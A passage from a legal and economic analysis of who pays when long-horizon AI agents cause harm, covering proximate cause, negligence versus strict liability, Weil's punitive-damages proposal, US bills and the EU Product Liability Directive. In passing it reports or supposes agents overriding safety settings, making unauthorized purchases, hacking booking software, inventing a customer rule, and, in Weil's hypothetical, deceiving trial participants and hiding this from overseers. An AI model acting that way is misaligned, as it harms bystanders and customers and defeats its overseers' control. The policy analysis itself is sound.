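In this example, the rules in the second and fourth rows work only if courts count more than two-thirds of the harms. The rule in the third row works if they count more than 40%. The result also depends on which harms they exclude. If courts excluded only the harms that the safeguard could not have stopped, a developer under strict liability would pay $300,000 without the safeguard and $200,000 with it, so it would make the right choice and use the safeguard.

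Whether the third or the fourth row describes a real developer's situation depends partly on evidence. The safeguard would have prevented three harms in five, so a victim who has only that average can show a 60% chance that its absence caused her injury. That is more likely than not, so every such victim can prove causation, including the two in five whom the safeguard would not have saved. If experts can use logs and replays to tell the victims apart, the developer pays only the three in five whom the safeguard would have saved. Better evidence makes individual verdicts more accurate, but here it would also remove the developer's reason to buy the safeguard.

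A weaker safeguard raises the opposite problem. If it costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 3%, it prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year and is worth buying. But it would have saved only 40% of victims, so every victim's claim fails and the developer pays nothing. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell 1983) showed that liability in proportion to the probability of causation avoids this problem. Without the safeguard, the developer would pay 40% of every loss, or $200,000 a year on average, so it would buy the safeguard.

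### What each party can do about a long chain

A developer can change how the agent behaves at every step by training the model to ask before risky actions, shipping it with narrow permissions and running monitoring software. One improvement protects every customer, and the developer can spread the cost across all of them. If it hosts the agent, it may also see similar failures at many companies. A broad view of foreseeability therefore gives it good reason to work on general tendencies, such as overriding safety settings. The developer has little reason to study Legionella, which is sensible as long as a deployer can do so more cheaply.

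Negligence does affect which precautions a developer prefers. Shavell notes that courts may ignore parts of a firm's conduct for lack of evidence, and that the firm may then take little care in those parts. A jury can easily understand that an approval step was missing, but it will have much more trouble judging whether another six weeks of safety training for the model would have been worthwhile. Developers therefore have more reason to add controls that a jury can see than to improve the model, even where better training would prevent more harm.

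The tests probably work best on deployers. A deployer knows which tools it has connected, can learn the hazards of one industry, and can often block a bad action with a fixed limit. A victim can usually prove both kinds of cause against a company that granted an unnecessary permission, as with the clinic's scheduling agent. The main weaknesses are that the deployer may not know how the model fails and may be a small company with little money.

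Users can do less about the middle of an agent's chain of actions, and the foreseeability test mostly limits their liability to careless delegation. Making them pay for a hidden error at action 611 would not help them find it. It might make them use agents less, which would be useful if they were using them too much, but making developers and deployers pay would also reduce use, because they will raise their prices and discourage the least valuable uses.

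Dividing the loss among these parties can weaken deterrence. Suppose the yearly chance of the $10 million harm stays at 5% unless all three take precautions, which would cost the developer $200,000, the deployer $50,000 and the landlord $20,000. If all three are careless and a jury would assign the developer 30% of the fault, the developer expects to pay $150,000 a year in damages. That is less than the cost of its precaution, so it would rather pay the damages.

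But the other two have cheap precautions and good reason to take them. Once they do, they are no longer at fault, and the developer alone faces the full $500,000, so it buys the safeguard too. William Landes and Richard Posner made an argument of this kind about two wrongdoers. The argument depends on courts recognizing that the careful parties were careful, and experiments with mock jurors give some reason to doubt that they will. It fails under strict liability with fixed shares, because a developer that always pays 30% gains only $90,000 from preventing $300,000 of harm, whatever the others do.

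### Herbosch on who should bear which losses

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses the same kind of economics to divide losses among developers, deployers and victims. He begins with people who choose to rely on an agent and are harmed as a result, such as a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. A client who bears the loss has reason to check the tool's work and to choose a better tool, and competition then rewards developers whose tools perform well.

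This works only if the client understands the risks, so developers should have to explain what their systems do badly. Because developers often can't fully predict these weaknesses, Herbosch thinks strict liability is probably the best rule for developers of very complex systems such as autonomous vehicles. The user's own carelessness would reduce what the developer owes.

The case for liability is stronger when the victim never chose the system. Herbosch's examples are a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car and a patient whose doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan. They may not know that AI is involved, so leaving the loss with them would not improve anyone's behavior. He would give such victims claims against both developer and deployer. A court would judge the deployer's decision to rely on the agent by the agent's complexity and what its developer had told the deployer, rather than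 hold the deployer strictly liable.

Herbosch also rejects the defense that an agent did no worse than a human. If a better system was reasonably available, he wants liability to push doctors and developers toward it. On that view, a landlord whose agent causes fewer illnesses than his old janitor did could still be careless for using an outdated agent.

His division mostly fits the way proximate cause treats bystanders, since harm to a cyclist or a tenant is an obvious risk of a badly made car or boiler agent. It differs more from current law on proof, because victims often have to prove that the developer was careless. His treatment of deployers also has a problem that he does not dwell on. If a deployer's duty grows with its knowledge, the deployer has some reason not to read the developer's warnings, unless courts also ask what it should have learned.

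### The reward for not looking

Under a foreseeability test, a developer can save money by not checking its agent for flaws. Suppose a developer strongly suspects that its agent has the flaw in the $10 million example, but nobody has written this down and only a $20,000 test would confirm it. If the test finds the flaw, the developer will have to buy the safeguard or be plainly careless, and the test and safeguard together cost $220,000. If it skips the test, it is liable only if a court decides that it should have run it. A developer that puts the chance of that at 30% expects to pay $150,000, so it skips the test.

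Shavell describes a similar problem in product research, where the first steps of an investigation can provide the evidence that a firm had a chance to reduce the risk. Knowing about a danger can also increase the award, since American juries may add punitive damages when a company consciously disregarded it.

Calabresi made a respectable economic argument for excusing risks that a company overlooked. People spend nothing to prevent harms they do not imagine, so he thought it pointless to threaten them with liability for those harms. But the threat also affects which harms people try to imagine. Shavell adds that excusing overlooked risks gives defendants a reason to lie about what they had considered, and that arguing over the excuse makes lawsuits more expensive. Ben-Shahar concludes that the law should excuse only risks that would have cost too much to discover, which he calls "expensive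 foreseeability".

Existing law can do much of this, because foreseeability covers what a defendant should have known. The developer in the example would run the test if it thought the chance of a court finding that it should have known was above 44%. Courts can raise that chance by treating the failure to run a cheap, standard test as careless in itself. Outside testers also help, because a developer can hardly claim not to know about results that Gray Swan has published about its model. The incentive not to test is strongest for unusual tests that no outsider runs and no plaintiff's expert thinks of.

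The developer's state of mind may also matter. Grady (2013), in *Causation and foreseeability*, argues that proximate-cause limits are prominent when a party left out a precaution inadvertently rather than deliberately. If so, a developer that decided not to test would get less protection than one that never thought of testing, although the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer made that decision.

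Developers of long-horizon agents also know that their products will do things nobody predicted, even if they can't say what. Ben-Shahar explains that liability for unforeseen harms can still be useful in that situation. Developers can't use it to decide which precaution to take, but it can discourage them from releasing an agent whose unforeseen harms are likely to be expensive.

### Distance from the harm

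Another worry is that developers could escape liability by putting more steps, or more companies, between themselves and the victim. The legal tests only partly justify this worry, because under *Hughes* the route to the injury need not be foreseeable, and a deployer's ordinary carelessness rarely excuses the developer.

There is a good economic reason to impose liability even when a harm came about in an unlikely way. Shavell imagines a driver who hits a neighbor's fence at 4:23 on a Tuesday and breaks the eighteenth through twenty-seventh pickets. Any accident is improbable when described in that much detail. The expected harm from careless driving is the sum of the expected harms from all these improbable accidents, so a law that excused each of them would leave drivers with no liability. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that could reach a bad result in ten thousand different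 ways.

Distance matters more in practice, because a long chain makes harm harder to trace. A tenant who never learns that an agent controlled the boiler will not sue anyone. If only half of victims trace their injuries to the developer, it has the same incentives as if courts counted only half the harm. Shavell shows that multiplying damages by the inverse of the chance of a lawsuit restores the right incentive, so in principle a court could double the damages in the cases that are brought. But American courts award punitive damages mainly for outrageous conduct, so these awards don't reliably make up for victims who never sue.

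Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent unauthorized purchases. If the same fault cost a million customers $30 each, the developer might pay none of the $30 million total unless the customers could sue as a group.

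### Vague tests

Uncertainty about the law can make firms too careful. In Shavell's second example, moderate care costs 3, high care costs 5, and moderate care is again best for society. This time, courts wrongly find a firm careless 33% of the time if it took moderate care, but only 5% if it took high care. Including damages, moderate care costs the firm 6.3 on average and high care costs 5.45, so the firm takes more care than is best for society.

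For agents, the excess may consist of precautions that are easy to prove. A developer might have its agent request approval for every action because each request leaves a record the developer can show a jury. This could make people less safe if supervisors then stop reading the requests.

Kahan's analysis weakens the prediction that firms will take excess care. Shavell's example assumes that a firm just short of the standard pays for the entire loss. If the firm pays only for the harm its shortfall caused, as in the example of the missing foot of fence, a small mistake costs it little, and it has less reason to exceed the standard by a large margin.

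If a developer thinks a court has a 50% chance of finding proximate cause, and extra care would not change that chance, it halves its expected damages and takes less care. Doubt about how much care is enough has the opposite effect. Long causal chains probably increase both kinds of doubt, and the two effects would cancel out only by luck. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, likewise finds that negligence can produce too much or too little care, depending on how likely the intervening events are. Tabbach, in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, adds that the result in an imperfect system depends on the type of precaution and how it relates to the level of activity. Liability may therefore affect a deployer's decision to install a temperature limit once differently from its decision to pay for human review on every job.

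The evidence that liability causes excess care is also weaker than lawyers tend to assume. The standard example is "defensive medicine", in which doctors supposedly order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Should Physicians be Afraid of Tort Claims?* (van Dijck, 2016) reviews the studies and finds reason to doubt that fear of claims has this effect.

### Losses larger than the company

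Someone who can't pay a judgment has less reason to avoid one. An uninsured developer with $3 million in assets treats a $10 million harm as a $3 million harm. Even if courts count every harm, a $200,000 safeguard saves this developer only $90,000 in expected payments under strict liability, or $150,000 under the version of negligence in which a careless developer pays for everything. Both savings are less than the safeguard costs, so the developer skips it. To have enough reason to buy it, the developer would need more than about $6.7 million in assets under strict liability, or $4 million under negligence.

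Large companies have the same problem with very large harms. Shavell gives the example of an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would matter only in an accident that cost far more than the owner could pay. A similar precaution for agents might be stronger isolation of a model during hacking tests. Liability gives a developer reason to prevent the first few billion dollars of harm, but much less reason to spend money on limiting harm beyond that.

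Proximate cause can make the problem worse by excusing the wrong party. Suppose a court holds that a two-person deployer's failure to install an update relieves a large developer of liability. The deployer can't pay, so neither company has much financial reason to prevent the next accident. Shavell argues that vicarious liability is most useful when the party that caused the harm is poor and a richer party can control it. By analogy, it would be useful to make a developer pay for a penniless deployer's mistakes if the developer hosts the agent and so has that control. It would be less useful if the developer has published the model's weights, because it then usually lacks that control.

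### Useful products

Negligence is rather generous to a careful developer, despite the innovation objection that liability will keep valuable agents off the market. Suppose an agent produces $300,000 of value a year, all for its developer. The developer buys the $200,000 safeguard, and the remaining 2% risk causes $200,000 of expected harm. Society is $100,000 a year worse off because the agent exists. Under negligence the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it makes a $100,000 profit and keeps selling. Under strict liability it would have to pay for that harm, which would turn the profit into a $100,000 loss, and it would stop selling.

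The objection is stronger when an agent benefits people who don't pay for it. Herbosch argues that accidents with early systems can teach developers to build safer ones, which benefits future users. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may give up on a product that society needs. He therefore wants society to bear some of the cost, for example through mandatory insurance or government subsidies. He recognizes that simply reducing liability would leave victims with more of the loss.

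If an agent's benefits justify public help, a subsidy is also better than reduced damages because it preserves the developer's incentive to take care. A fixed payment for offering the agent doesn't change the developer's reasons for buying the $200,000 safeguard. Halving the developer's damages has the same effect as counting only half the harm, so under strict liability the developer would no longer buy the safeguard.

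New products may also face a bias in court. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012), from the libertarian Cato Institute, raises the concern that a legal bias against novel risks would discourage products that create new kinds of risk but can be safer overall. For example, an agent might prevent ten scaldings that a tired janitor would have caused, and then cause one case of Legionnaires' disease. The sick tenant sues, but the ten other people don't know that the agent protected them. A jury that hears only from her may conclude that the agent should never have been used. But if a cheap temperature limit could have prevented her illness, preventing the ten scaldings doesn't excuse the developer for leaving it out.

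### Evidence on deterrence

No published study seems to have measured whether proximate-cause rules change how companies build or use AI agents. Research in other fields is mostly inconclusive about whether tort liability has any deterrent effect. The question is hard to study because states often change several rules at once, and because insurance separates the person who takes care from the company that pays.

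Some of the results don't fit the simple model well. In American states between 1981 and 2000, caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer accidental deaths outside traffic, as were several other reforms that favored defendants. One possible explanation is that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. At least one reform of that period was associated with more deaths, and none of these associations proves that the reforms caused the changes.

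A study of childbirth provides better evidence on harms with several possible defendants. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. Complications fell where states limited joint and several liability and rose where they capped damages for pain and suffering. Both results are consistent with doctors taking more care when they, rather than a richer hospital, must pay for their mistakes. That supports making each party in an agent case pay for its own carelessness, although a doctor in a delivery room can see much more of what is happening than a landlord who has left an agent to run his boilers.

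Companies also fix some problems without a court order. Haykel describes how a support chatbot at Cursor, a coding company, invented a rule limiting customers to one device. Many canceled their subscriptions, and the company apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. Amazon quickly updated Alexa after it suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a charger. Customers can pressure a company this way when they notice a fault and can take their business elsewhere. A tenant who has never heard of the agent in her basement can do neither, so she depends more on the threat of a lawsuit.

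## Would strict liability or a new statute do better?

Strict liability would help many people whom AI agents injure, because they would no longer have to prove that a company was careless. They would still have to prove proximate cause, so the company would not be liable for everything that followed from its agent's actions. Most current bills would also keep proximate cause. They differ more in whom the victim can sue and for what kinds of loss.

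### What strict liability leaves in place

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under § 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a company's blasting frightened mother minks on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The farmer did not have to prove that the blasting was careless, but he lost because Washington's highest court limited strict liability to the dangers that make blasting abnormally dangerous, such as flying rock. Frightening minks into killing their young was not one of those dangers. This is the risk rule again, applied to the dangers of an activity instead of those of a careless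 act.

Superseding cause also remains a defense under strict liability, though a weaker one. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves in Alaska stole explosives from a storage magazine and blew up the rest to hide the theft. The state's highest court accepted that a later act could excuse a strictly liable defendant. It held that the thieves' act did not, because explosion is the risk that makes storing explosives dangerous and it is not highly extraordinary for thieves to destroy evidence.

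Suppose a court decided that training a powerful AI model is abnormally dangerous. If its reason was that the model might help terrorists make a bioweapon, strict liability wouldn't cover the tenant's Legionnaires' disease, just as it didn't cover the mink farmer's loss. If its reason was that nobody can reliably control what a capable agent does, her illness would fall within the danger. So the parties would still argue over how broadly to describe the risk, but they would do so when deciding what makes the activity abnormally dangerous.

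The change would help her more with factual cause. In a negligence claim, she has to prove that some precaution the developer carelessly left out would probably have saved her, and a safeguard that would have saved only 40% of victims gives her nothing. If liability attaches to the activity itself, the comparison is with a world in which the agent was not running. Nobody has to estimate what another six weeks of safety training would have done. (Strict product liability is less generous, because there the defect must have caused the harm, which usually brings back the comparison with a better design.)

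Two limits in § 20 would still exclude many claims. The activity must be uncommon, and although only a few companies train the most powerful models, many people use agents, so a landlord's use of one would probably not qualify. The section also covers only physical harm, so Hugging Face could not recover under it.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. But Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

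Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks negligence law is inadequate, mainly because courts examine too little of what a defendant did. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts in AI cases to likewise examine a developer's tests and safeguards, but probably not its decision to release a system it did not understand. A developer that ran all the standard tests would then escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

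Delaying a release is a precaution, so a jury could find it careless for a company to ship a product with a known and serious weakness. But the plaintiff would need the company's internal records to prove what its engineers knew, and judges seldom let negligence claims become trials of whether a useful product should exist.

Weil's second argument, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Negligence requires only established precautions, so it gives a developer little reason to invent better ones. A developer that pays for every harm has reason to research safeguards that a court could not have required.

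Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worried that strict liability might hold back innovation. He answers that strict liability discourages a product only when the expected harm exceeds the benefit, and that governments should reward wider public benefits with subsidies. The economic reasoning is sound, but it depends on governments actually paying those subsidies.

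Another critic, Kevin Frazier, fears that differing state liability rules would burden small developers, and thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's concern about small developers is fair, since a large company can absorb a judgment that would bankrupt a startup. His point about norms is weaker against strict liability than against negligence. Strict liability does not depend on reasonable care, so it is easier to apply if nobody can yet say what reasonable care involves.

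If the developer must pay all the damages, a deployer that could have blocked unsafe boiler settings for $4,000 has less reason to do so. A sensible strict-liability rule would therefore let the developer recover part of them from a careless deployer.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

A company can't pay more than it has, whether or not liability requires fault. Weil proposes collecting earlier, by adding punitive damages when an agent causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster.

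He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would get $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

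The award would be 200 times the compensation, which is hard to reconcile with American constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process. Courts may consider harm that could have happened but did not, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits this to potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's trillion dollars of harm would have fallen on other people. Weil acknowledges that courts have resisted high multiples and that current doctrine requires malice or recklessness. State legislatures could abolish the malice or recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit on multiples.

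The jury's estimate is also unreliable. If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive damages are $200 million, and at 2% they are $20 billion. No expert could confidently choose between those figures. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and has to make it before anything has gone wrong. That is true, but a regulator who guesses badly can revise the rule, while a jury's award falls on one company at once.

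Even a perfect estimate might produce too small an award. If each deployment of such a system creates a risk that costs society $2 billion, but only one deployment in ten leads to a lawsuit of this kind, a $2 billion award means the developer expects to pay only $200 million per deployment. The award would have to be $20 billion to account for the nine deployments that don't lead to a lawsuit.

Weil argues that the largest catastrophe punitive damages can cover depends on how many "warning shots" there are for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the limit is 1,000 times the most a company could pay, or $10 trillion for a company that could pay $10 billion. If there are only ten, the limit for that company is $100 billion.

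Companies might also learn to prevent the warning shots without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a system not to deceive trial participants while leaving its other goals alone. Weil accepts that this is a real danger and would allow the punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to reduce the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger one. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that they start paying for the risk when they deploy.

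His proposals are limited because he thinks liability works badly for long and complicated chains of causation. In his example, Meta publishes a model, rival laboratories learn from it, the competition makes OpenAI hurry, and OpenAI releases a system that hurts someone. He considers a suit against Meta for that harm implausible. But that chain runs through independent companies making their own decisions, whereas the same few companies are responsible for all 900 of an agent's actions in one building.

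### The administration's view

The Trump administration also favors liability, but thinks existing law provides enough of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On October 9, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

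Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That describes strict liability, which American law does not generally impose on people who write software. Under existing law, the creators are liable if someone can prove that they were careless or that a product was defective, and usually only if this caused injury or property damage.

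Existing law works well in some cases. The patient whose heart scan the clinic's agent canceled could successfully sue the software firm today. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who brings cases against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem. These laws help least when the loss is purely financial, when better training would have prevented fewer than half of the harms, or when no known precaution would have stopped the agent.

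### The intent requirement in hacking law

Existing law also leaves a gap when agents hack. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim sue for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, usually if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. Such a claim would therefore avoid the economic loss rule, the main obstacle to a negligence claim by Hugging Face. But the Act's principal offenses require that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorization, and the Act expressly rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

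Axios reports an incident in Australia that closely resembles the invented case of Alice and her midnight class. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent reportedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. In the United States, a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the break-in, because the agent itself can't be prosecuted. But the user wanted a place in a class, and the developer presumably had no idea that the class existed.

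Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is true of hacking law when nobody told the agent to break in. But a user who orders a hack intends it and so can be liable, and a careless developer may be liable in negligence if the victim's loss is of a kind that negligence law covers.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, responds to this gap. It would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc describes the developer's wrong as failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

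For developers, that standard is close to negligence, and it doesn't require proof that anyone wanted a break-in. Proximate cause would be easy to prove, because the limits are meant to prevent hacks. The hard disputes would be over which limits are reasonable for a model that security researchers also use, and whether those limits would have stopped this attack. Criminal liability for operators needs more care, because it would be harsh to convict a man who only asked for a place in a fitness class, unless he had ignored signs of what his agent might do.

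### How the bills compare

Four other proposals would cover more than hacking. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) on September 29, 2025. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The fourth is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. None of the five proposals is law.

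| Proposal | Who would pay | What makes them liable | Proximate cause and later acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Every claim requires proximate cause. Foreseeable misuse does not excuse the developer. |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking, and for developers a failure to set reasonable limits | Courts would presume a proximate-cause limit. |
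| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm by their agents, even if they took reasonable care | Courts would presume a proximate-cause limit. |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers | A model's unintended action against a third party | Courts would presume a proximate-cause limit. |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm, without any fault | Very remote developers escape. The model's autonomy is no defense. |

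The presumption comes from *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), where the Supreme Court explained that it generally reads a federal right to sue as covering only injuries that the violation proximately caused. Congress can override the presumption, but only in the statute's text.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* may matter most for its definition of harm, which includes financial and reputational injury. In the example of the clinic's scheduling agent, a hospital that lost $40,000 in scanner fees probably could not sue the software firm in negligence, but it could sue under this bill. Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI would be less certain to succeed, because the bill judges a design by what the developer could have done at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had not sold or distributed its prototype.

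The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an agent's strange habits were never part of its design. The strict-liability claim requires that the product was unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way, but the injury itself need not be foreseeable. A landlord using an agent to save energy is entirely foreseeable. But the tenant must also prove that the defect was a proximate cause of her illness, and the developer could then again point out how odd the harm was.

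The bill's rule for deployers is less satisfactory. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse is "the proximate cause" of the harm. Elsewhere the bill uses "a proximate cause". A deployer's lawyer would argue that the difference is deliberate, so a deployer is not liable for misuse whenever a defect also contributed to the harm.

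A property-software company that carelessly connects an agent to boilers has done neither of these things. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the company from the suit on request. To hold the company liable, the tenant would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill leaves alone except where the two conflict. This is a strange result, because the company could have prevented her illness most cheaply.

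On the other hand, the bill deals well with a developer that cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. The deployer then owes whatever the developer would have owed, which gives deployers a reason to avoid such developers. The bill also prevents developers from waiving liability in their contracts with deployers. Its rule for cases where both are at fault is muddled. It makes each "jointly and severally" liable, but only for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused, which is really several liability.

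### Catastrophes only

The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for harm involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A single sick tenant would get nothing under the Act, but deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models count together over any twelve months. If the same mistake occurred in hundreds of buildings and 500 tenants fell seriously ill within a year, they could all sue. The first 499 would have no claim under the Act until the 500th fell ill, and they might not know of one another.

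Its rule on autonomy goes further than California's AB 316. A defendant could not argue in defense that the model acted autonomously or "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". AB 316 still lets defendants argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The Act still uses proximate cause in three places. It excludes developers whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could call it a proximate cause. It also uses proximate cause, along with closeness in time and function, to divide damages among the developers who are liable. And it limits the liability of a company that publishes its model's weights to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, with no such express limit for a company that keeps its weights private. However, the Act declares frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity "within the meaning of the common law",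 so a defense lawyer could try to argue that the mink case still applies.

The drafters plainly meant the Act to cover deliberate misuse, since the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives help with a bioweapon as its main example. But the Act applies to harm "caused by" a model, and nothing in it expressly prevents a developer from arguing that a terrorist's crime was a superseding cause, though one added sentence would settle the question.

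The Act does not make deployers or users liable, although other laws would still apply to them. Exempting them is easier to defend here than in the AI LEAD Act, because few deployers could pay for a catastrophe. Speaking about liability generally, Anat Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

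### What counts as unintended?

The CLAIM Act draft would help the tenant most. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, and that one illness could be enough to make them liable.

The SAFE AI Act's limit to unintended actions is harder to apply. It seems meant for the case that existing law handles worst, in which an agent injures a stranger and no human meant any harm. If a landlord orders his agent to freeze a tenant out, the action is intended, and the tenant can sue him. But an agent that lowers a tank's temperature to save energy is pursuing the landlord's goal. The developer could say that the landlord intended the savings and the temperature was only a means to them. The tenant would answer that nobody intended water at 42°C. Lawyers have the same argument about broad and narrow descriptions when they dispute foreseeability.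 The drafters could avoid it by referring to actions that no person specifically authorized.

### Proposals to shield developers

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect a developer from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product at work. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). The professional would remain responsible for checking the output. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

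In effect, the bill would turn the professional into a superseding cause by statute. There is some precedent in drug law, where a maker that properly warns doctors about a medicine has usually done its duty to their patients, because the doctor decides whether to prescribe it. The idea suits a tool that suggests a diagnosis and waits for a doctor to agree, but not a long-horizon agent, because a heating engineer who gives an agent a six-week job can't realistically check 900 actions. The engineer may learn from a published model card that the agent sometimes overrides safety settings, but can't use the card to see when that is happening.

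MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes safe harbors that several states have considered for companies that follow a recognized risk management system. Haykel discusses a similar bargain, in which companies would get immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. How good such a bargain is depends almost entirely on the audit. If an auditor spends only a week running tests of fifty actions each, the public gives up its right to sue and gets very little in return.

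Haykel's other alternative is a fund that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. A fund still needs a rule about causation, or it would have to pay for every illness in a building with an AI agent. The American compensation program for vaccine injuries presumes causation for listed conditions that appear within set periods after vaccination. Someone could write a similar list for agents that run boilers, but general-purpose agents can cause too many kinds of harm for a list to cover.

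### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already replaced its 1985 directive on defective products with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The new directive applies strict liability to defective products and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. This settles for Europe whether software is a product, which American courts still dispute. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

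The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

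Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Legionnaires' disease is a typical result of keeping a water tank too cool, so this presumption would help the tenant considerably. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

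Under Article 13 of the directive, a company's liability is also not reduced when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the agent defective, the manufacturer owes the victim the full amount and must then try to recover the money from the hacker. A landlord's failure to act on complaints would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the tenant either, although the tenant's own carelessness could.

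That rule leaves some room for superseding cause. It applies when the defect and the third party both caused the damage, and national courts still decide whether the defect was a cause. A manufacturer can therefore still argue that a deployer who rewrote the agent was the only cause, although anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also becomes liable as a manufacturer.

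Unforeseeability can also still prevent liability. Unless a member state has removed the defense, a manufacturer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The erupting bath in *Doughty* was a similar case. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a developer can't obtain the defense by avoiding tests that others could have run.

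Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property used exclusively for work does not count, nor does data used for professional purposes. A claimant can recover money lost because of an injury, but not purely financial loss. These rules protect the tenant well, but Hugging Face, the hospital, and a consumer whose agent signed an expensive contract would get nothing. OpenAI would also have a defense to any claim over its July tests, because it had not placed the prototype on the market.

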